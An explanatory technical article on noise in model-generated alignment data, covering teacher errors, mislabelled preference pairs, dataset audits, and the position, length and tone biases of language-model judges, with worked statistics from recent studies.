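# Noise in model-generated alignment data: judge bias, principle-driven generation and quality filtering

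## What are model-generated training signals, and why are they noisy?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and knowledge but does not make it a useful assistant. In a second phase, called alignment, they teach it to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people approve of. People used to supply most of the material for this phase by writing sample answers and comparing pairs of responses. This work is slow and expensive, and it gets harder as models approach or pass the annotators' ability. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu et al., 2024) argues for automating it on these grounds. Developers now often take the material from other language models.

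Model-generated training data contains the errors of the models that produced it. A training example is noisy when the response to be imitated is wrong or poor, or when the label marks the worse of two responses as better.

### Two kinds of signal

The model that produces the training data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." For supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes that rain wears salt out of rocks, rivers carry it to the sea, and the salt stays behind when seawater evaporates. The developer stores the prompt and response together and trains the student to reproduce the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This procedure does not distinguish good responses from bad ones, so the student is trained to reproduce both.

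A preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the second response gives the same account as the first but adds that fish make some of the salt. A judge, which is a language model that scores a response or chooses the better of two, receives the prompt and both responses and outputs "first". The stored record then holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. This introduces a new kind of mistake, because the label can be wrong even when both responses are fine.

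In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) showed how to make responses in bulk. They started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, eight instructions from the growing pool, six human-written and two generated earlier, and had it write new ones. The same model then wrote an input and an output for each instruction. Their filters caught near-duplicates and malformed text, but none tested whether an answer was right. The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

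Preference pairs are used to train the student in one of two ways. The older method uses a reward model, which learns from the pairs to give any single response a numerical score. The student writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the student towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the preferences or the rewards in place of people. Cao and colleagues say that RLAIF works as well as human feedback or better, and that its main difficulty is the quality of the preference data.

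Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the student on the pairs themselves. In the notation of Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, each pair has a margin

m = β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, π the probability that the student assigns to a response, π_ref the probability under a frozen reference model, and β a scaling constant. The margin is positive when training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. At m = 0 the loss is 0.69, and at m = 2 it is 0.13. Training therefore widens the margin in the recorded direction, whichever direction that is. Swap the label in the example above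 and the same formula pushes the student towards the fish.

### Random and systematic error

Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can have very different effects on the model trained on them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 preference pairs have the wrong label. If a faulty script swapped winner and loser at random, with a one in ten chance for each pair, no feature of the text predicts which pairs are wrong, and right labels outnumber wrong ones by about nine to one in any large group of pairs. If instead all 1,000 wrong labels fall on pairs in which the worse response was a bulleted list, the errors follow a rule that the student model can learn, and training rewards it for doing so.

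The faulty script produces random error, which is unrelated to the content of the prompt or response once the correct label is fixed. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models this in the usual way, as a clean dataset in which each label flips with the same probability ε. The bulleted lists produce systematic error, which recurs with some property of the prompt or response, so a model can learn it. Real data contains both kinds. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) associates random feedback with inattentive crowd workers and systematic errors with model judges. It also replaces the constant ε with an error probability ρ(x) that depends on the example, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement than simple ones.

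Running a judge several times and taking the majority vote reduces random error but not systematic bias. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a certain pair and its verdicts vary independently from run to run, a majority vote over five runs is right 84% of the time. But if some property of the pair misleads the judge so that it is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 32%.

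Changing the judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a check in which three general language models judged pairs that Jev, a specialised judge model, had got wrong with high confidence. This gave 36 verdicts on each of three test sets. If the models had erred independently, about 18, 15 and 28 of those verdicts would have repeated Jev's wrong answer, but 33, 35 and 36 did. The models' verdicts therefore cannot be treated as independent, even though some of the shared errors may really be faults in the reference labels. The human raters were unanimous on only six of the pairs from one test set and on none from the other two.

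Teacher responses also have systematic errors. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 generate an input before its answer, it tended to produce inputs with the same answer. For grammatical error detection, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so a student trained on that set could do well by never reporting an error. They solved this by reversing the order for classification tasks, setting the answer first and then generating an input to match.

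### Why one model gives different answers

A language model does not hold a stored answer to a prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one token, and the model computes the next distribution with that token in place. After "rivers carry the", the distribution might put 60% on "salt", 25% on "minerals" and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

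p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Two runs on one prompt part ways at the first token on which the draws differ, and everything afterwards depends on that difference.

A developer can remove the variation by always taking the most probable token, but the answer may still be wrong. This also reduces the variety that a training set needs. Long, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation*, warn that simple prompts often give highly repetitive data even at a high temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more frequent.

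The step-by-step procedure also carries mistakes forward. If a worked solution contains the error 17 × 6 = 112, the model bases every later token on it, and the most probable continuation is a consistent calculation with a wrong answer. Cao and colleagues describe the same failure in chains of reasoning, where a single sampled path can end in a plausible but wrong answer. Sampling several paths and taking the most common final answer often gives better results than relying on one. This suggests that part of the error comes from random sampling, because voting could not remove a mistake that appeared in most of the samples.

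Ambiguous prompts add another kind of variation. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may answer Atlanta in one run and Tbilisi in the next, and each answer is correct on one reading of the question. Long and colleagues attribute noisy samples mainly to ambiguous prompts and hallucination, the fluent production of false content. Hallucination is only partly random. A teacher model trained on data containing a wrong date may repeat that date in nearly every sample, which makes the error systematic.

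Small error rates add up over a long response. Suppose a teacher model's response makes 20 factual claims, each 98% likely to be right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one such response in three contains an error. With 50 claims, the chance that all are right falls to 36%. This is consistent with Long and colleagues' observation that factual errors and irrelevant content are more pronounced in long, complex or specialised text.

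The 67% figure assumes independent errors, which is a simplification. Mistakes carry forward, so a response with one error is likely to have several. For a given error rate per claim, this clustering raises the share of fully correct responses. That share ranges from 60%, if no response has more than one error, to 98%, if the 20 claims in each response are either all correct or all wrong. The 67% figure is near the bottom of this range, and a real teacher probably produces a somewhat larger share of fully correct responses, though its flawed responses have more errors than independence would predict.

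For preference data, sampling happens twice because the judge is also a language model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a single model's judgments as unstable because each verdict reflects both the judge's sensitivity to prompt wording and random variation in its output.

### Why two samples from one model make a hard pair

Developers often build a preference pair by sampling the same model twice. Both responses come from the same weights and the same prompt, so they tend to share their strengths and their gaps, and the difference in quality is often small. Small differences are hard to label correctly, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952, puts numbers on how hard. It gives each response a quality q and sets the chance that a judge names response A over response B at

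P(A over B) = σ(q_A − q_B)

with the same logistic function that DPO uses. With no gap in quality the label is a coin toss. A gap of 0.2 gives the better response a 55% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Among 1,000 pairs with the small gap, about 450 end up with the wrong label, against about 120 among 1,000 pairs with the large one.

The model also predicts that two independent judges will name the same winner in 79% of pairs at a gap of 2, but in only 50.5% at a gap of 0.2. A dataset of near-equal pairs should therefore produce low agreement, even if every judge is competent and careful.

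This kind of noise falls between the two definitions given earlier. Its frequency depends on the content, because errors are more common when the two responses are close in quality, but its direction does not, because no feature of the text determines which response wins by mistake. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates this noise by flipping labels more often on pairs whose responses get similar scores from a reward model. Cho and colleagues also account for ties, treating each recorded pair as clean, flipped or tied. Reversing the label corrects a flipped pair, but a tied pair has no correct winner, so any label on it pushes the student in an arbitrary direction.

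*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports an experiment on grammar correction that fits this account. Four people compared candidate corrections in 100 pairs that three model judges had already labelled. The judges had been unanimous on half of the pairs and had split two to one on the rest. The human annotators reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs but only 38% of the split ones, so people and models largely found the same pairs hard. When the annotators reached a consensus, the model label matched it in 77.4% of unanimous pairs and 57.9% of split pairs, though these percentages are based on just 31 and 19 pairs.

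Closeness explains only part of the remaining disagreement. When a pair compared a rewritten sentence with a more lightly edited one, the human consensus favoured the rewrite 83.3% of the time, while the judges favoured it 66.7% of the time. A student model trained on the judges' preferences could learn this systematic difference.

The responses in a pair can come from different models. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, collects responses from many models of differing strength, which makes wide gaps in quality more common. Prompting one teacher in two contrasting ways can also widen the gap, and this method is discussed later with written principles.

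### What audits have found

The oldest figures concern teacher responses and come from *Self-Instruct*, in which one author checked 200 of the generated examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input was suitable in 79%, and the output was a correct and acceptable response in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. Mistakes carried forward from one part to the next could explain the decline from instruction to output, although outputs are also harder to write.

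A similar check for *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023), which used smaller models, rated 77% of examples good when they had only an instruction and an output, and 55% when they also had an input. Both audits are dated, since GPT-3 had not yet been trained to follow instructions and was far weaker than any teacher in use in 2026. Despite the noise, training GPT-3 on its own generated examples raised its word-overlap score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9.

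Newer estimates of noise in preference data come more from software and models than from people. Pan and colleagues ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored both responses in each pair with a separate reward model and counted how often the recorded winner scored higher. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave randomly chosen records to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each alongside a similar record that seemed to contradict it, and asked which labels were wrong.

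| Dataset | Source of labels | Method | Share in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Model | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 6.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Model | Reward model disagrees (Djuhera and colleagues) | 20–30% |
| HelpSteer | Human | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 3.6% |
| HelpSteer | Human | Reward model disagrees (Djuhera and colleagues) | 20–30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Human and model | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 1.4% |
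| HH-RLHF | Human | Model arbitrator (Song and colleagues) | 14.9% |
| HH-RLHF | Human | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 39.0% |
| SHP | Human | Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | 47.8% |

Estimates for a single dataset differ by a factor of two and a half or more, and much of the spread comes from differences in method. Pan and colleagues work with single responses. For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, they reduce each rating to above or below the median, which doesn't measure which of two responses is better. Their count for HH-RLHF is 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so the program apparently received each response alone, labelled as a winner or loser. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would appear mislabelled, and the 39% would overstate the share of wrong comparisons.

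Disagreement with a reward model is not an error rate either, because the reward model also makes mistakes. If the two disagreed on 25% of pairs and the reward model were perfect, 25% of the labels would be wrong. If the reward model instead made errors independently of the labels, about 14% of the labels would be wrong if it erred on 15% of pairs, and none if it erred on 25%. Errors shared by the labels and the reward model would not appear as disagreement. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that near-identical responses cause part of the disagreement, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. In a fifth dataset, of code, the reward model agreed with the recorded winner more often, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot.

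Song and colleagues measured how much the number of label errors found depends on which model checks the labels. In the test portion of HH-RLHF, Gemini confirmed 191 errors among the pairs their method flagged. They also gave these pairs to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Any two models agreed on 60–68% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Counting a label as wrong only if at least two models say so leaves 118 errors, and requiring all three leaves 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

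The true error rate of HH-RLHF is unknown. The arbitrator's figure is about 15%, while earlier work cited in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* puts it above 25%. A substantial minority of the labels are probably wrong or arbitrary. Human labels are therefore not a reliable ground truth, but the low Cleanlab figure for UltraFeedback does not show that model labels are cleaner.

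### Two remedies

In their discussion of data quality, Cao and colleagues describe training signals from teachers as often "noisy due to the inherent randomness in model generation". This explanation fits sampled responses and near-equal pairs, but not errors that a teacher repeats in every sample. Their survey treats those errors separately, as teacher bias, and suggests using several teachers to address it.

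They name two main lines of work for dealing with noise. One generates better data by giving the teacher detailed and refined principles, as in the Orca models and AttrPrompt. The other uses an evaluation measure or a filter to extract the better part of an existing dataset, as in Reflection-Tuning and Microsoft's Phi models. They add that noise-tolerant training algorithms may also help.

The first of the two main remedies, principle-driven generation, acts before an example exists by changing what the teacher is likely to write. A rule against unsupported causes might keep the teacher from mentioning fish when it explains why seas are salty. The second, quality filtering, can only keep or drop finished examples, so if every stored explanation mentions fish, a filter can remove them all but can't correct them.

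## How large is position bias in model judges?

Position bias is a model judge's tendency to favour one of two responses because of its place in the prompt. Researchers test for it by asking the judge to compare each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time.

In the earlier example about the salty sea, let A be the correct explanation and B the one that mentions fish. The judge reads A then B and outputs "first", so A wins. It then reads B then A and outputs "first" again, so B wins. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order, whatever the true ranking is. Testing a judge this way therefore requires no human labels.

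If a developer asks the judge only once per pair and randomizes which response goes first, about half the labels are wrong on pairs where the verdict changes with the order. A judge that reverses its verdict on 40% of pairs therefore mislabels about 20% of all pairs for this reason alone, in addition to any mistakes on the other 60%.

### What each measure misses

If a judge sees each pair of responses in both orders and must always pick a winner, it picks either the same response twice or the same slot twice. If F is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice, and S is the share on which the second slot does, then the reversal rate is F + S and consistency after swapping is 1 − F − S.

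Many studies also report how far the first slot's share of all verdicts lies from one half. Each consistent pair gives one win to each slot, so

first-place win rate = ½ + (F − S)/2

Reversals in opposite directions cancel in this formula. A judge with F = 12% and S = 12% has a first-place rate of one half but reverses its verdict on 24% of pairs. Under the formula, the first-place rate can differ from one half by at most half the reversal rate.

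The reversal rate detects position bias even when a judge's errors are split evenly between the two slots, but it doesn't show which slot a judge favors. It also becomes ambiguous when the judge may answer "equal". In one of Zarei and colleagues' tests that allowed this answer, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose the same slot in both orders on 12.8% of the pairs. On another 26.4%, it named a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Its consistency is 87% if these half-ties don't count as disagreement, and 61% if they do. High consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer response would give the same verdict in both orders.

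A first-place rate taken from a single order has a worse flaw, because it mixes bias with quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual test set for judges, human annotators favoured the response labelled A on four of the five criteria, preferring it in 58–64% of the comparisons where they chose a winner. A judge that agreed with them perfectly would look biased towards the first slot if it saw only the original order.

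*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that separating a judge's preference on content from its position bias requires both orders. The proof models the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. In slightly simplified notation, let d be the judge's preference for A on content and b its bias toward the first slot. The log-odds are d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second. Either value alone could come from any number of combinations of d and b. With both orders, d is half the sum of the two log-odds and b is half their difference.

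If A wins 80% of the time in the first slot and 40% in the second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so d = 0.49 and b = 0.90. Without position bias, A would win 62% of the time. Between two equally good responses, the one in the first slot would win 71% of the time. The 80% figure alone could also come from an unbiased judge that strongly prefers A. The proof assumes that b is the same for every pair, which is doubtful for real judges. Most judges also return only a verdict, not a probability, so estimating b takes many swapped pairs.

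### Telling bias from random error

A judge with no position bias at all still reverses some pairs, because its output can vary from call to call. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, derive a limit on how many. Suppose the judge picks the better response with probability p, independently in each order. It reverses the pair when it is right in one order and wrong in the other, which happens with probability

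p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 18% at p = 0.9 and 42% at p = 0.7. It peaks at 50% at p = 0.5, when the judge is guessing. Pairs differ in difficulty, so p varies, but the average across pairs still can't exceed 50%.

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q. It reverses the pair whenever the same slot wins twice, with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

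This equals 1 − 2q(1 − q), so it never falls below 50%. At q = 0.88 it is about 79%. A reversal rate clearly above 50% in a large sample therefore cannot come from independent random error alone.

A judge can have position bias even if its reversal rate is below 50%, because real judges respond to both content and position. Suppose a judge picks the better response 95% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. When the order is swapped, the judge reverses its verdict on 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55, or 45.5%, of pairs. This rate is below 50%, even though the judge picks the first response in 70% of all verdicts.

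Comparing F with S is a more sensitive test. If the judge's errors are purely random, F and S both equal p(1 − p), because the judge is equally likely to err whichever slot holds the better response. In the previous example, F is about 43% and S about 3%. Equal values don't prove that the errors are random, because a judge that favoured the first slot on code and the second on essays could still have equal F and S over a mixed dataset.

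### What the studies found

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that popularised model judges, reported both position bias and high agreement between judges and people. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues) then showed that the order of the responses could change which model ranked higher. Judges of that period mostly favoured the first response.

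Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, put the reversal rates in earlier work at 25–50%. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 response pairs with expert human verdicts, and showed each judge the pairs in both orders. They measured how far the share of verdicts favoring the first response was from one half. This difference ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. The median was 0.045, and only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded 0.1. Reversal rates, reported for 17 of the judges, averaged 9.9% and ranged from 3.5% to 18.9%.

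MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B reversed similar shares of pairs, 18.1% and 18.9%, but their first-place rates differed from one half by 0.020 and 0.192 respectively. Judged by first-place rate alone, MiniMax M2.7 would appear nearly unbiased.

The distances call for some caution because, for nine of the 17 judges, they are more than half the reversal rate, which is impossible for a judge that must name a winner. MT-Bench allows ties, which can lower the first slot's share of verdicts without any position bias, so ties may explain the excess. The two figures may also be defined differently. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of most models that have it, so their results may not hold for judges that reason before they answer.

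Awuni and colleagues found far more reversals. They mainly studied judges' preference for their own model family, and had four families of open-weight models from 2024 judge one another's responses to 194 prompts. Six pairings, two orders and four judges gave 9,312 verdicts. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs overall, with rates of 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. Gemma's rate is well above the 50% ceiling for reversals due to chance, and Yi's is slightly above it. For Llama and Qwen, the reversal rate alone can't separate bias from chance.

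The first-place rate across the panel was 77.8%, which makes F about 56 percentage points larger than S. This difference matches the total reversal rate, so almost no reversals can have favoured the second slot, and random error cannot explain such a lopsided split. Awuni and colleagues tested old models in compressed form, so their result is weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026.

In other settings, judges often favour the second slot. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and four judges compare the summaries, which gave 1,200 pairs per judge. They held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because longer summaries had been winning most comparisons. They also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries in the prompt. The table shows the results when the judge had to name a winner. The last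 column is calculated from the formula for the first-place rate.

| Judge | Article placed | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Reversal rate | First-place win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
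| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, is a real example of the balanced judge. When the article comes last, its first-place rate is within a percentage point of 50%, yet it reverses its verdict on nearly a quarter of pairs. GPT-5-mini is almost as balanced when the article comes first, but reverses its verdict on 27% of pairs. When the article comes last, every judge in the table favours the second slot at least slightly.

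Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders and allowing ties. On average, judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second slot in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, so a good part of the instability came from judges switching between a winner and a tie. Results varied widely between judges. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first slot in both orders in 45.7% of decisions and kept 31.1% of its verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 87% and favoured neither slot. GPT-5 leaned towards the second slot, choosing it in both orders in 6.1% of decisions, compared with 1.0% for the first. DeepSeek-V3 was balanced between the slots, at 3.9% and 4.0%, but changed 22% of its verdicts.

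Judges favoured the first response more strongly in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The English part of the benchmark has different tasks and older responses, so language may not be the cause. The bias also varied by criterion, and was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness.

The same judge's position bias varied in size and direction across these studies. GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and on 28% or 46% of the summary pairs, depending on the layout. In the multilingual test it changed 33% of its verdicts. It favoured the first slot in the multilingual test and the second on the summaries. Developers therefore need to measure a judge's position bias on the prompt and kind of responses they use, rather than rely on a published figure.

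### How much of it is chance?

Repeating a judge's prompt with the responses in the same order gives a baseline for the reversal rate. If order had no effect, swapping the responses would change the verdict no more often than repeating the prompt. Zarei and colleagues made this comparison possible by running identical prompts three times on 50 of their articles, with the article placed last.

| Judge | Verdict changes when repeated in the same order | Verdict changes when the order is swapped |
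|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Chance accounts for almost none of GPT-4o-mini's reversals. It could account for more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's, which is consistent with that model's nearly equal values of F and S in the same layout. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b reason before answering, and their output varies between calls even when the experimenter asks for the most probable text.

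High repeatability is not evidence against position bias, because a judge that always picked the first slot would repeat itself perfectly. Norman and colleagues found that the two most repeatable of their 17 judges also had the first-place rates furthest from one half. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. MiniMax M2.7, which had a balanced first-place rate, had the lowest repeatability, at 0.888, so random error probably explains a good part of its 18.1% reversal rate.

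Repeatability also varies widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two strong responses 50 times on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. On average, it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Some of this variation is probably position bias, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, and a judge that always chose the first response shown would therefore split its verdicts about evenly between the two.

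Random error can also produce contradictory verdicts when a judge compares more than two responses in pairs. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted such cycles in sets of four responses, where a judge makes six comparisons. At least one cycle appeared in 5.0% of sets for GPT-5.2 and in up to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce at least one in 62.5% of sets.

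These figures can be used to estimate a rough error rate. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge errs on each comparison independently with a small probability e. A single error creates a cycle if it falls on A and C, B and D, or A and D, while an error on neighbours only changes the ranking. The cycle rate is then about 3e, so rates of 5% to 8% correspond to errors in roughly 2–3% of comparisons. This estimate is probably too low, because judges err most often on responses of similar quality, and neighbours in the ranking are the most similar.

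The cycle rate also depends on how readily the judge calls ties, because a tie cannot be part of a cycle. With one prompt, Liu and colleagues' main judge, Qwen3-32B, was 85.7% accurate and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. A more cautious prompt cut cycles to 2.3% of sets but lowered accuracy to 76.8%.

Liu and colleagues treat cycles as a sign of random error, which follows from their noise model, but position bias can also produce them. A judge that always chooses the first slot will produce a perfect cycle with no randomness if it sees the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A in those orders. The summary study by Zarei and colleagues suggests that little incoherence remains once order effects are removed. They looked at groups of three summaries in which the judge had a consistent winner for every pair. At most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle, and in four of the eight combinations of judge and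 layout none did. Some of these results rest on small samples, with as few as 117 of 800 groups qualifying.

### What raises the bias

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that position bias grows as the responses get closer in quality, as the log-odds model above predicts. With the pull of the first slot fixed at b = 1, the judge reverses its verdict on 61% of pairs when its preference on content, d, is 0. The rate falls to 50% at d = 1, 29% at d = 2 and 13% at d = 3, because a clear difference in quality outweighs the pull. Position therefore matters most for inputs like two samples from one model, which is what preference pairs are usually made from.

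Position bias depends on how large a quality gap the judge can detect. Norman and colleagues repeated their test on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult items, many in mathematics and code, labeled by correctness. The average reversal rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3%, and for GPT-4o-mini it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, it fell from just under 4% to about 2%. These two judges also agreed best with the correct answers. A judge that can find the error in a proof can easily choose between the pair, but to a weaker judge both proofs look plausible, and their order can determine its choice.

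Zarei and colleagues could not identify the vulnerable pairs from their text. Reversed pairs had an average similarity of 0.876 on a standard embedding measure, against 0.868 for consistent pairs, a negligible difference. They suggest that position determines the verdict when the judge is forced to choose and has little other basis for choosing. That remains plausible because similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality, as when two summaries share nearly every word but one contains a wrong number.

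Small changes to the prompt can affect verdicts as much as the responses do. When Zarei and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer "equal", it did so on one pair in 1,200 when the article came first. Even so, its reversal rate rose from 53% to 70%, and the share of verdicts favoring the first slot rose from 76% to 85%.

One proposed cause is causal attention, the rule in most language models that the computation for each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The judge can therefore use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. Early text also feeds into the computation of everything after it, and this influence builds up over the model's layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links causal attention to a bias towards earlier positions. Position encoding, which gives the model information about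 where each token stands, can have the opposite effect, because several common schemes weaken the connection between distant tokens. Together, the two effects could explain the finding in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) that models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt.

The summary study is a partial test of these ideas. DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b switched which slot they favoured when the article moved. A fixed pull towards early text would have favoured the first slot in both layouts, and a fixed pull towards recent text would have favoured the second. A simple preference for the letter A cannot explain the switch either, because the first summary had that letter in both layouts. In seven of the eight rows of the table, the favoured slot is the one next to the article, though in one of these by only a single point.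 Distance from the text the judge has to consult therefore seems to matter, as position encoding would suggest.

This evidence is indirect because Zarei and colleagues changed the prompt, not the attention mechanism or the encoding. Architecture is also unlikely to be the only cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash presumably both use causal attention, yet their position bias on MT-Bench, measured as distance from one half, was 0.002 and 0.125 respectively. Differences in size or training probably determine how much the architecture's bias affects the verdict.

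## What other biases do model judges have?

Swapping two responses exposes position bias because only their positions change. Most other biases depend on the response itself, so a judge that favours length, its own model family or an emotional tone picks the same response in both orders and looks reliable. A swap exposes these other biases only when they are tied to the label of a position. For example, if the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer "Assistant B", and that claim is left unchanged when the responses are swapped, a judge swayed by it will choose a different response after the swap.

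These biases are also harder to tell from sound judgment than a bias toward response order, which has nothing to do with quality. Length, tone and authorship often are related to quality. A longer explanation, for example, may cover more. To tell bias from sound judgment, researchers either edit a response so that only the suspect feature changes, or compare the judge's verdicts with people's on the same pairs.

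### Changing one feature at a time

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges for bias by editing responses in pairs where the better response was known. The judges were two language models from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which are specialised judges such as Jev that return a probability for each option without writing text. The edits included padding a response, adding a fake citation, rewriting it in a cheerful or angry tone, and appending a sentence about what most people prefer.

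To subtract chance reversals, they sent every original prompt twice and calculated

excess = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change on repetition)

If 12% of verdicts change when a fake citation is added and 4% change when the judgment is repeated, the excess is 8 percentage points. A bias counts only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 5 points.

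CALM, an earlier benchmark, padded only the worse response. This can expose a judge that rewards padding but not one that dislikes it, since that judge would still pick the better response. Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM's tests and added one that pads the better response. Switching to the other response in that test may sometimes be reasonable, though, because both responses reach the correct answer and the better one is better because it is clearer, which padding can undo.

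The typed decision models had more biases than the 2026 language models, and emotional tone affected them most. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

### Length

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer responses regardless of their quality. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which such effects accounted for 20–40% of the variance in verdicts. If this is variance explained in the usual sense, the correlation would be 0.45–0.63. In their own test on MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which explains at most about 0.01% of the variance. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error is about 0.02, so none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

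Mikhailov and colleagues reached a different result in their multilingual study. Model judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer responses more than people did.

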